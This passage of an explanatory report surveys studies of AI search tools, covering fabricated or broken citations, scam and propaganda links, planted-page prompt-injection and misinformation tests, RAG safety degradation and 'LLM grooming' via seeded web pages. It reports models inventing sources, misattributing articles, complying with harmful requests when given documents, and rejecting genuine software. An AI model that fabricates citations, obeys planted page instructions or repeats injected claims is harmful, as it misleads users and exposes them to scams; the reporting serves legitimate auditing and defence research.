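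Answers to questions about regional websites and overseas delivery were the most likely to include a risky site, at 16%. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT et Gemini peuvent vous diriger vers de faux sites marchands*, answers about big brands included risky sites about half as often as answers about small ones. Data voids may explain both results. If a small brand has no Australian shop, a fake one may be the only page that seems to answer the question.

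The security company ESET monitored ChatGPT's search results for 30 days and found links to fake shops, cryptocurrency scams and imitation login pages. ESET New Zealand's *Kiwis Warned as AI Search Results Direct Users to Scam Sites* (2026) does not report how often these links appeared, but describes the sites as already classified as unsafe. If ESET had classified them before ChatGPT linked to them, checking the links against ESET's list would have caught them.

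A case from June is easier to trace. Shah (2026), in *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites*, reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT linking to fake websites for two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. Live search explains the links more simply than Ask Silver's suggestion that someone had "poisoned" the model, which Landymore, in *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams*, takes to mean planting malicious pages in its training data. OpenAI responded by removing the fake shops from ChatGPT's search index, which would not reliably stop a model from repeating addresses it had learned in training.

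Even so, the index may not be entirely at fault. Dunelm was still trading and had an official online shop. Russell & Bromley had lost its own website after the retailer Next bought it, so the model had no official shop to choose in that case.

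## Citations to missing pages and to the wrong article

When a citation leads to an error page or the wrong article, either the model or the index may be at fault. People usually blame the model, assuming in the case of an error page that it made the address up, and they are often right. But an outdated index can also supply a dead address, and an index that lacks the correct article can't give it to the model.

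### The Tow Center test

In early 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools on ten articles from each of 20 news publishers. They gave each tool an excerpt from each article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. The error rate was 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer.

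As a control that the CREST-Search study lacked, the researchers used only excerpts that brought up the original article in Google's first three results, so the articles were online and a good index could find them. But most of the tools didn't use Google's index, and they may not have searched for the excerpt's exact words. A model that reduces a paragraph to a few keywords loses the exact match that makes the article easy to find. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of 200 excerpts. If it shortened its queries, some of those errors began with the model.

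Most of Gemini's failures probably came from the model or from Google's rules for it, rather than from a weak index, because Google had found every article. Ten of the 20 publishers allowed Gemini to use their content, yet it gave only one completely correct answer. It also declined some questions that looked political.

Grok 3 and Gemini gave broken links most often. For Grok 3, 154 of 200 citations (77%) led to error pages. A separate Columbia Journalism Review article on Grok reports 102 "404" errors, which mean that the site can't find the page, so the higher figure may include other kinds of error. Neither figure separates pages that had disappeared from pages that never existed. But link rot, the gradual disappearance of web pages, is very unlikely to explain so many failures, because the articles were still online and the Pew Research Center estimated that only a quarter of web pages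 from 2013 to 2023 had disappeared. Grok probably invented most of these addresses, sometimes after identifying the article correctly.

### Copies in place of originals

Some tools found the right text but linked to a copy of it. Perplexity Pro cited republished versions for three of the ten *Texas Tribune* excerpts, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the paper. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article.

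These two cases may have different causes. *USA Today* blocks ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects pages for its search, so the index may have held only the Yahoo copy. The partnership makes that explanation less likely for the *Tribune*. More likely, the index ranked the copy above the original, or the model had both and chose the copy. The retrieved set would show which, but the Tow researchers couldn't see it.

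A publisher's crawler settings don't reliably show what an index holds. Publishers list which crawlers they allow in a file called robots.txt, but a crawler can ignore it. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked it, either because it ignored the file or because it found the text elsewhere. A publisher whose robots.txt file allows a crawler may also block it by other means, which the researchers couldn't see. The *San Francisco Chronicle* allowed OpenAI's crawler, but ChatGPT identified only one of its ten excerpts and gave no link for it.

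Paywalls can also lead a model to a different version of a story. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) tested models on 140 news articles through AI companies' developer interfaces. Models often covered a paywalled story by retrieving a free version from another outlet, although in the logs some cited paywalled pages directly. A free version is a good citation for a reader who only wants to check a fact, but it is the wrong answer for someone who asked which outlet published the story first.

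### Later audits of news answers

Later audits mostly used ordinary news questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters put 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31% of them. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity.

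Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to verify. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini repeatedly credited CBC News but linked to five pages from other organizations. A poor index could explain why Gemini had no CBC page, but not why it credited CBC anyway. Each broadcaster had told the assistants to use its material where possible, which probably contributed to the problem. Ordinary users rarely add such an instruction, so they may see the problem less often.

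A model can also treat an empty search result as evidence that something didn't happen. The Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's site, 1tv.ge, and answered that, according to 1tv.ge, he had not. The site had no coverage of it, so the index correctly returned nothing and the model made the error.

Broadcasters in Norway, Belgium and Portugal found convincing links to pages that did not exist, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. For those, the broadcaster can check its publishing records, which are better evidence than a public archive. Norway's NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed articles on controversial subjects.

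The BBC had run a similar test earlier. Between the two rounds, its share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. In Poland, a readership research organization repeated the study and presented its findings in January 2026. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, describes the results as similar to those from other countries.

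Every morning in September 2025, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for Québec's five most important news stories and the specific address of an article for each. In J-Source's *I used AI chatbots as a source of news for a month*, he reports that only 37% of 839 responses included a complete, legitimate address. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, 311 links led to an article, 239 were incomplete and 140 did not work. The incomplete links opened a news outlet's home page or one of its sections, so a test for dead links would miss them.

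Roy also found that Gemini had invented a source. It cited an outlet called fake-example.ca for a story about a school bus drivers' strike. Neither the outlet nor the strike existed, and the buses were off the road because of a technical problem. The index is very unlikely to have supplied that source.

In a larger test from May 2026, the startup Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and graded their accuracy, bias and choice of sources, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The test doesn't show whether broken links have become rarer.

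### How many links never existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch measured how often models cite broken links, and used the Wayback Machine to separate stale links from hallucinated ones. They checked about 23,000 links from ten models' answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the links did not open, and 3% to 13% had no archived copy either. The table shows six of the ten models. Two are deep research agents, which search many times and write long reports.

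| Model | Links | Did not open | No archived copy | Archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o-search-preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

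Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than ordinary search models do (10.7% versus 4.8%). But this result mostly reflects one product, Gemini's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented links less often than the average search model. Gemini's agent gave 113 links per report, and about 15 of them neither opened nor had an archived copy.

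The two Gemini products probably share a model and an index, so the difference between 4.8% and 13.3% more likely comes from how the agent collects and writes up its sources. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend the addresses of several pages into a new one, while OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited. They can't confirm either idea from outside.

By the table's percentages, four OpenAI search models produced about 109 links that did not open, and none counted as stale because none had an archived copy. If these models were copying addresses from a real index, a few of the dead pages should have been in the archive. Rao and colleagues infer from this that the models wrote addresses without relying on search results. That is plausible, but the archive check could also be at fault. If a product adds a tracking tag to its links, searching the archive for the tagged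 address may miss a copy saved without the tag.

Gaps in the archive may make the rates of invented links too high, although the researchers describe them as lower bounds. Search still seems to help a great deal. In a medical study that Rao and colleagues cite, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that models without web access gave valid addresses only 40% to 70% of the time.

A second part of the study is more informative about the index. Rao and colleagues put expert questions from 32 fields to three newer models and collected 168,021 links, about 8% of which did not open. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they took the links from parts of the response whose names suggest they list search results, whether or not the answer cited them. GPT-5.1 had 46 links per question in this data but only 11 in the link-checking experiment. The dead-link rates of 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude therefore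 probably describe search results. Claude's rate reached 17.4% in medicine, and the researchers note that medical sites often move or remove pages as guidelines change. Gemini's 4.2% isn't directly comparable if its links came from a list of cited pages.

### What a link checker misses

With the link checker described earlier, only 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links failed to open, but that figure may be too low. Another breakdown in the study lists 1.8% of the model's links as likely invented, although that count covers every link the model proposed and may include some it later replaced.

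The checker couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visits. The researchers opened 600 such links from their earlier data in a full browser and found that 89% belonged to working pages or sites.

A working link may still be a bad citation. The experiment didn't test whether the replacement pages supported the sentences, and a model can pass the check by replacing a dead link with a home page.

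### Four checks on a bad link

Suppose the Euro 2024 answer cites a page on UEFA's site, but the link leads to an error. Four checks help find the cause.

1. **Does the link open?** It is best to try it in an ordinary browser, because many sites turn away automated programs. In the browser test, 99.7% of the links that had returned a "forbidden" error to the program were not dead.

2. **Did the page ever exist?** An archived copy shows that it did, and its date matters. If the page still worked a week after the answer appeared, it disappeared later and neither the model nor the index made a mistake. Some of the stale links in Rao and colleagues' data may be of this kind, since another team had collected the answers earlier.

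3. **Was the address in the retrieved set?** This is the most useful check for assigning blame, because the model didn't invent an address that the index returned. If the index didn't return it, the model may have remembered an old address from its training data, so an archived copy alone doesn't prove that the index was out of date.

4. **Does the page support the sentence?** If the UEFA page opens but never mentions a fourth title, the model probably misread it or attached the wrong link. The page may also have changed since the index stored it, which an archived copy can show.

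| Does it open? | Archived copy? | In the retrieved set? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | The index held an outdated address, unless the page disappeared after the answer |
| No | Yes | No | The model remembered an old address, or the log is incomplete |
| No | No | Yes | The index supplied a bad address, or the archive missed a real page |
| No | No | No | The model invented the address, or both the log and the archive have gaps |
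| Yes, but the page does not support the sentence | Not needed unless the page changed | Yes | The model misread the page or misplaced the link |
| Yes, but the page does not support the sentence | Not needed unless the page changed | No | The model guessed or remembered the address, or the log is incomplete |

A copy of an article can pass all four checks, because it opens and supports the sentence. If the user asked for the original, the tester also has to check whether the search retrieved it. If it did, the model is at fault for citing the copy. If it didn't, the index may have ranked the original too low, the publisher may have kept it out of the index, or the model may have written a poor query.

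Most outsiders can't do the third check. Without it, a dead link with no archived copy is fairly good evidence that the model is at fault, especially when the site's owner confirms that the page never existed. If an archived copy exists, the link could have come from either the index or the model's memory.

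## The same search results given to different models

Some researchers run a swap test that changes only the model. They build their own search program, give the same pages to several language models and compare the answers. If one model fails more often than another, the index can't explain the difference. The difference comes from the models, or from the program around them if that differs too.

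This design explains differences between models but not the failures they share, which may come from the pages. The reverse design keeps the model the same and changes the search results. For example, *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) runs OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with the same prompt and tools on results from different search providers.

### One bad page among real results

*SafeSearch*, which Jianshuo Dong and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests what models do with a single unreliable page. The test program fetches the top five Google results for an ordinary question and adds the unreliable page to the end of the list. A language model writes that page for the test, and the page is never put online, so no real user can come across it.

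The 300 test cases include 60 for each of five risks: misinformation, bias, advertising, harmful output and prompt injection, in which a page contains instructions aimed at the model. GPT-4.1-mini judges each answer against a checklist written for that case, and human reviewers agreed with its verdicts more than 95% of the time.

The researchers kept a case only if it passed two checks with Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. First, the model had to avoid the unsafe answer when it saw only the real results, which shows that the failure comes from the planted page and not from the question. Second, it had to be able to give the unsafe answer when it also saw the planted page. The second check raises the failure rates because it removes pages that couldn't mislead even a small model. The cases also concern events after the models' training ended, so a model can't check the page against what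 it learned in training.

Dong and colleagues put 17 models into three kinds of search agent, their term for a language model combined with search tools:

- In the search workflow, the program searches for the user's exact words and hands the results to the model.
- With tool calling, the model decides whether to search and writes its own queries, up to three.
- The deep research agent splits the question into parts, searches, looks for gaps and searches again, for up to three rounds.

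Only the search workflow keeps the retrieved set fully constant. In the other two, the results also reflect how well each model searches.

### How much the models differed

In the search workflow, the attack success rate (the share of cases where the answer showed the unsafe result) ranged from 18.4% for the most resistant model to 90.5% for GPT-4.1-mini. The average was 63.1%. All 17 models read the same six pages for each question, so the whole 72-point gap comes from differences between the models.

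With tool calling, the average fell to 49.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 4.6%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, usually did better than other models.

GPT-4.1-mini also wrote the planted pages, and it may be unusually likely to accept text it wrote. That can't explain much, because three other models had rates of 85% or more in the same workflow.

Misinformation was the hardest risk to resist, with an average rate of 72.9% in the search workflow, compared with 55.3% for prompt injection. A false claim about a recent event looks like any other claim, so it is harder to spot than an instruction to the model, which looks out of place on a web page.

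These rates measure response risk, not citation risk. A response that repeats the planted claim counts as a failure even if it doesn't cite the page, while one that cites the page and warns the reader about it probably doesn't count.

The models in *SafeSearch* date from 2025. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on 13 mostly newer models, with planted pages that promoted a particular product or service. The planted pages' success rate was 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The tasks are too different for these lower rates to prove that models have improved, but the difference between the two models confirms that the choice of model matters a great deal.

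A model may also have a low rate because it rejects genuine material along with the false. In a side test on add-ons for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a genuine program for running agents, in 8 of 10 cases that included no planted pages. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and accepted fake add-ons in 17 of 18 cases. A fair comparison of models therefore has to count the good pages they reject as well as the bad ones they accept.

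Other models respond to doubtful pages by not answering. When *DeepStress* (2026) made retrieved documents look less and less trustworthy, GPT-based agents more often gave no final answer. Search-R1, an open model trained to search, kept answering as before, and its accuracy stayed between 78% and 80%. Ignoring the warning signs did no harm in this test, but the same behavior would be dangerous if the pages were false.

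### The program around the model

GPT-4.1-mini's rate was 90.5% in the search workflow, 77.8% with tool calling and 57.4% in the deep research agent, so a developer who tested only one design could easily misjudge the model.

Deep research looks like the safest design in large part because it searches more. Dong and colleagues limited GPT-4.1-mini to three, six or nine searches. In one version the model could stop early, and in the other it had to use all of them.

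| Agent design | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, may stop early | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Tool calling, must use all | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |
| Deep research, may stop early | 63.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Deep research, must use all | 59.4% | 56.4% | 46.2% |

A higher limit made no difference to tool calling when the model could stop early, presumably because it stopped after one or two searches anyway. When the model had to keep searching, tool calling became safer than deep research.

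The test makes extra searches look more helpful than they may be in practice. The planted page appears only in the first search, so every later search returns real results that can contradict it. In a data void, later searches may find more bad pages.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, measured how much search results affect an agent's answers by keeping the agent fixed and changing only what its searches returned. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct answer.

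| What the searches returned | Score of Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|
| Correct pages | 44.8 |
| Misleading pages at first, then correct ones | 39.1 |
| Nothing | 22.3 |
| Misleading pages every time | 4.7 |

The model recovered well from an early bad result but did worse with constant bad results than with none. GPT-4o, a stronger model, fell even further, from 65.8 with correct pages to 2.8 with misleading ones. So a model that does well in *SafeSearch* could still fail badly with an index that contains little besides misleading pages.

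In the search workflow, the attack success rate also rose when the program passed the model fewer results per search, because the planted page then made up more of what the model read. The app's developer usually chooses how many results to pass on, often to save money.

The same program can even make one model safer and another more vulnerable to attack. When Chen, Ren and colleagues ran three models inside OpenClaw with its default settings, two became safer, but one kind of attack on Gemini 3 Flash became much more successful. A model's safety result therefore applies only to the program it was tested in.

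### Reminders and filters

Dong and colleagues tested two defences. Adding a reminder about unreliable websites to the model's instructions had little effect. Having GPT-4.1-mini check the search results and remove suspicious pages cut the attack success rate roughly in half for the two agents they tried.

The filter caught 44.2% of the planted pages, which accounts for most of the improvement. Real deceptive pages may be harder to catch, since nobody designed the planted ones to avoid detection.

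GPT-4.1-mini recognized 44.2% of the bad pages when checking them was its only task. When it had to answer a question in the search workflow, it avoided the unsafe result in fewer than 10% of cases. It evidently has some ability to judge sources but doesn't use that ability while answering, and a general reminder isn't enough to change this.

More specific warnings help some models. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models against attacks that change in response to defences. In the first round on HotpotQA, describing the current attacks in the model's instructions raised GLM-5.1's accuracy from 30% to 82%, but Qwen3-Max's only from 20% to 22%. Both had scored 92% without any attack.

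Averaged over the five models and three sets of questions, the adaptive attacks succeeded in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the round, and in 61% to 65% after the researchers updated the defences. Two older attacks that don't adapt succeeded in 21% and 56% of cases before the defences were in place.

These successes include many cases where the model found its sources in conflict and gave no answer rather than a false one. In the first round on one set of questions, GLM-5.1 relied on a forged page in 20% of cases and gave no answer in 59%. The experiment covers only puzzle-like questions with short answers, but it is a good reason not to assume that a low rate on a fixed set of pages will last.

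### How often a model meets a bad page

A planted page shows how a model handles bad evidence but not how often it receives any. The share of answers that are unsafe in normal use, F, depends on both:

F = b·a + (1 − b)·s

Here b is the share of questions for which the retrieved set contains a bad page, a is the share of those questions that get an unsafe answer, and s is the share of the remaining questions that get an unsafe answer. *SafeSearch* plants a bad page every time, so b is always 1 and the test measures only a. Dong and colleagues describe their rate as a measure of susceptibility, not of how often deployed products fail.

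They did look for bad pages in live results. In a large sample of searches like those that users make, 380 of 8,933 top-ranked results, or 4.3%, came from content farms or similar sites. Content farms publish shallow articles in bulk, usually to earn money from advertising. If such results were spread evenly, a search that returned five pages would include at least one of them about 20% of the time:

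1 − (1 − 0.043)⁵ ≈ 0.20

Poor pages are probably not spread evenly across searches. Some subjects attract many and others almost none, so fewer than 20% of searches would return any, but some would return several at once.

This 20% and GPT-4.1-mini's 90.5% apply to different kinds of bad page. Most content-farm pages are merely thin, whereas each planted page supports a specific unsafe answer. Multiplying the two numbers therefore doesn't show that 18% of the model's answers are unsafe.

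A second observation comes closer to measuring actual harm. Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 health questions with and without search, and its yes-or-no answer changed in 46 cases. The changed answers were often more accepting of risky or unproven treatments. The questions were obscure and had no settled answers, which makes poor search results more likely, so the share of changed answers is probably lower for ordinary health questions. A model's answers also vary from run to run, so some of the 46 might have changed without search.

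Dong and colleagues describe a failure of this kind outside the laboratory. ChatGPT gave a developer code from an unreliable page on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500. The search returned the page and the model passed on its code, so both contributed to the failure.

### Unsafe answers from safe pages

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* that a careful model can give an unsafe answer even with good pages, so s is not necessarily close to zero. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means finding documents for a question and giving the model both.

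The researchers asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions that the models should have refused with or without documents. In one condition, the models answered from memory. In another, they received five paragraphs from English Wikipedia and had to answer only from those. The search used each question's exact words, so every model received the same paragraphs for that question.

The five paragraphs contained no harmful answer to the question in 94.7% of cases. The table shows how often six of the models answered unsafely.

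| Model | No documents | Only safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B (v0.2) | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

The numbers for Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, fit directly into the formula:

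F = 0.053 × 31.5% + 0.947 × 7.9% ≈ 1.7% + 7.5% = 9.2%

Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents and 9.2% of the time with them. Unsafe documents were far more likely than safe ones to lead to unsafe answers, but they were so rare that about 82% of the unsafe answers came from sets of safe documents. Removing every unsafe paragraph would have lowered the rate only from 9.2% to about 7.9%.

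An and colleagues found two ways a model can produce an unsafe answer from safe documents. It may repurpose their information. For example, one document explained why some people deny climate change and how to respond, and a model used it to write a misleading speech in favor of denial. The model may also add dangerous details from its own memory, even when instructed to use only the documents. The researchers suspect this happens because summarizing sources differs from the situations in which the model was trained to refuse. A single document was enough to change a model's behavior, and more documents made unsafe answers more likely.

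Gemma-7B seems to be an exception, but mostly because it was bad at the task. It refused 22% of harmless questions even though the documents contained the answer. Zephyr-7B was not very safe to begin with, so its safety could not fall much.

The increases may be somewhat exaggerated. Llama Guard 2 judged the answers, and like the later version in the CREST-Search study, it may flag text that only discusses harm, whereas a plain refusal contains little to flag. Some unsafe paragraphs may also have been labeled safe, because two judges had to agree before a document counted as unsafe. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the same paragraphs and its results hardly changed, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

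Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, obtained a similar result with real web pages. They controlled which page each of eight open models received and varied whether it supported or opposed the harmful request. Even pages that opposed the request, for example by warning of the dangers, increased harmful compliance by an average of 25% compared with no page. The researchers conclude that the harmful content came from the model, not the page.

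Compliance with harmful requests also depended on when the model fetched the page. On a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), answers averaged 2.66 when the model fetched the page while handling the request and 2.44 when it had fetched the same page in an earlier turn. The difference is small but was statistically significant for seven of the eight models. Since the model and the page were the same in both cases, the difference must come from the program that connects them.

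### Search agents and the models inside them

In the study by An and colleagues, the model did not decide whether to search. Qiusi Zhan and colleagues at the University of Illinois and Amazon tested agents that do. Their 2026 paper, *SafeSearch*, is unrelated to the planted-page study of the same name by Dong and colleagues. Users in Zhan's study ask for something harmful, whereas those in Dong's ask innocent questions.

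Zhan and colleagues compared the same model answering alone, always receiving documents, and acting as an agent that chose whether to search. They also trained two of the agents further, rewarding them only for correct answers to ordinary questions. All searches ran on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table gives the share of harmful answers to 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety test.

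| Model | Alone | Always given documents | Search agent | Agent trained for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% | – |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% | – |

Three of the four models became more harmful as agents. The exception was the largest, Qwen2.5-14B. Models were more harmful when they were always given documents than when they could choose whether to search, probably because an agent can refuse without searching. Size alone doesn't seem to prevent the harm, though. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) tested Google's Gemma models from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and safety fell at every size when the model became an agent.

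Training Qwen2.5-7B to give correct answers raised its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 45.5% to 54.9%, but it also raised the rate of harmful answers to StrongREJECT from 27.3% to 36.3%. The trained model searched more often, including with unsafe queries. Across the agents, unsafe queries were correlated with harmful answers, but that doesn't prove that the queries caused them, because the worst requests may lead to both.

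Tests of possible fixes are better evidence about the cause. Removing unsafe documents from the trained Qwen2.5-7B's search results lowered its share of harmful answers only from 36.3% to 35.2%. Blocking unsafe searches lowered it to 31.1%. If harmful pages were the main problem, the document filter should have lowered the share much further, unless it missed most of them.

Training the model for safety as well as correctness worked far better. Zhan and colleagues rewarded safe search queries and safe, helpful answers to harmful requests. Harmful answers fell to 3.3%, and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at 54.9%. Part of the improvement probably came from searching less. The agent searched on 4.9% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 68.6% after training for correctness alone.

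These experiments used small models and a copy of Wikipedia, so the percentages probably don't apply to current commercial products on the open web. They do show that a model and an index can each seem safe when tested alone but fail together. Llama-3-8B refuses almost every harmful question when it works without search, and a Wikipedia paragraph about climate denial is harmless to someone who reads it. An auditor therefore has to test the model and index together to find the problem, and compare several combinations of them to decide which is at fault.

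Neither part is faulty by itself, but the problem is better fixed on the model's side. An index that returns an accurate page on how to answer climate denial is working correctly, and hiding the page would hurt everyone who needs it. The people who train the model and build the program around it can teach it to refuse as reliably with documents as without them. Screening cited pages, as Ou and colleagues propose, wouldn't help, because if the misleading speech cited the Wikipedia article, the link would lead to a page that explains how to rebut the speech.

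## Kremlin-linked sites in chatbot answers

Researchers disagree about how much real propaganda reaches chatbots, mainly in the case of the Pravda network, about 150 Moscow-based websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. It suspected that the network was deliberately publishing for chatbots. Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reported a rate of 5% and attributed the Pravda citations to data voids, which are topics that few reliable sources cover.

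Both explanations can be true at once, because anyone can create a data void by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has covered. The Pravda links probably came from the search index rather than the model, but most of the false answers that Alyukov and colleagues found didn't rely on those links.

### Two tactics called grooming

NewsGuard's suspicion goes by the name of LLM grooming (LLM stands for large language model). People use the term for two different tactics.

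One way for a propagandist to get false claims into chatbot answers is to seed training data, by publishing false pages in the hope that AI companies will train their models on them. If this works, the model can repeat the claims even with search turned off, and removing the pages from a search index won't stop it.

The other method is to publish propaganda on the web for chatbots to find when they search. This can work even if the model learned nothing false in training, because the index returns a propaganda page and the model treats it as true or at least cites it. Removing the page from the index helps until the same story appears on another site.

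The Pravda network could be affecting both the model and the search index. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network floods search results and web crawlers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, which spread just 207 false claims, according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*.

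A working link to a Pravda article is mainly evidence of web seeding, since models are bad at recalling addresses without search. A false claim with no such link could come from either tactic, or from neither. Repeating the question with search turned off would help, because a model that still makes the claim must have learned it or made it up. Alyukov and colleagues didn't do this; they let each chatbot decide whether to search, as their appendix *Additional methodological details* (2025) explains, so some answers may not have used an index.

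### What the 416 answers contained

On April 22, 2025, the researchers put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked in English from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city, for a total of 416 answers. Every prompt also asked for an explanation and a list of sources with links.

21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four did both, using a Pravda link to support the false claim. Of the other 30 that cited Pravda, ten said that reports conflicted, ten called the claim unverified, nine connected the claim to disinformation outlets or campaigns, and one warned that the Pravda site itself was known for disinformation. So the chatbots usually doubted the claim but rarely told readers what kind of site they were linking to.

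The other 17 of the 21 false answers did not use a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 (13.5% of its answers in each city) and never cited a Pravda site. Blocking the whole network would probably have prevented at most four of the false answers, unless the chatbots also read Pravda pages they didn't cite.

The 17 may have come from other sites carrying the same stories. Sadeghi (2025), a NewsGuard editor, writes in *AI and Data Voids* that the Pravda sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian falsehoods, now with links to other propaganda sites. The model may also have misread good pages. Alyukov and colleagues say that chatbots' answers often contradict the sources they cite.

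Gemini was also less consistent than the other chatbots. Two instances of it answering the same question disagreed on the false claim 17% of the time on average, compared with 3% to 4% for the others. An index is unlikely to change that much within a day, so the variation probably came from the model, which may have searched in one run and answered from memory in the next.

### Same model, different search

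The appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025) lists the questions behind the 34 Pravda citations.

| Type of question | Questions asked | Questions that drew a Pravda citation | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 2 | 14 (Copilot 8, Grok-2 6) |
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow claims matching Pravda stories | 5 | 3 | 20 (all Copilot) |

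Copilot gave 28 of the 34 and ChatGPT gave none, even though the Copilot mode in this study ran on GPT-4o, the same model as ChatGPT. This comes close to a swap test that keeps the model and changes the search, and it suggests the cause is Microsoft's index or the program around the model. The test isn't clean, because Microsoft may have given the model different settings and instructions, and ChatGPT may have searched less often.

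Copilot's citations also fit an index problem. On three of the questions, all eight instances cited a Pravda site, as one would expect if the same page ranked high in every search.

The chatbots were also less likely to cite Russian state-controlled media when the researchers asked from Manchester than from Bern. The models were presumably the same in both cities, so the difference more likely came from the search results.

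### How well the data-void explanation holds up

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, the chatbots would have cited Pravda on all kinds of questions. They cited it only on narrow questions where reliable coverage was scarce, so the researchers conclude that the chatbots used the sources they could find.

The sample is too small to carry much of this. The 34 citations came from only five of the 13 questions, and eight answers to the same question from the same chatbot are not eight separate tests. If the five questions had fallen at random among the 13, the chance that none would be one of the three broad ones is:

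C(10, 5) / C(13, 5) = 252 / 1,287 ≈ 0.20

A result that chance would produce one time in five is weak evidence. The study's own regression finds a significant effect (p < 0.05), but it treats all 416 answers as independent observations.

The narrow questions differed from the broad ones in wording as well as in the amount of coverage. The researchers wrote five of the narrow questions to match particular Pravda stories, including the same names, numbers and places. A search engine that matches words would favor those stories even if good pages on the subject existed. To separate the effect of wording from that of scarce coverage, a tester could ask about the same claims in different words, or ask equally detailed questions about subjects with plenty of coverage.

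The study also did not measure how many reliable pages were available in the supposed voids, which an ordinary search for each question would have shown. The five questions from NewsGuard's report had at least one reliable source, the report itself, in which NewsGuard had called the claims false a month earlier.

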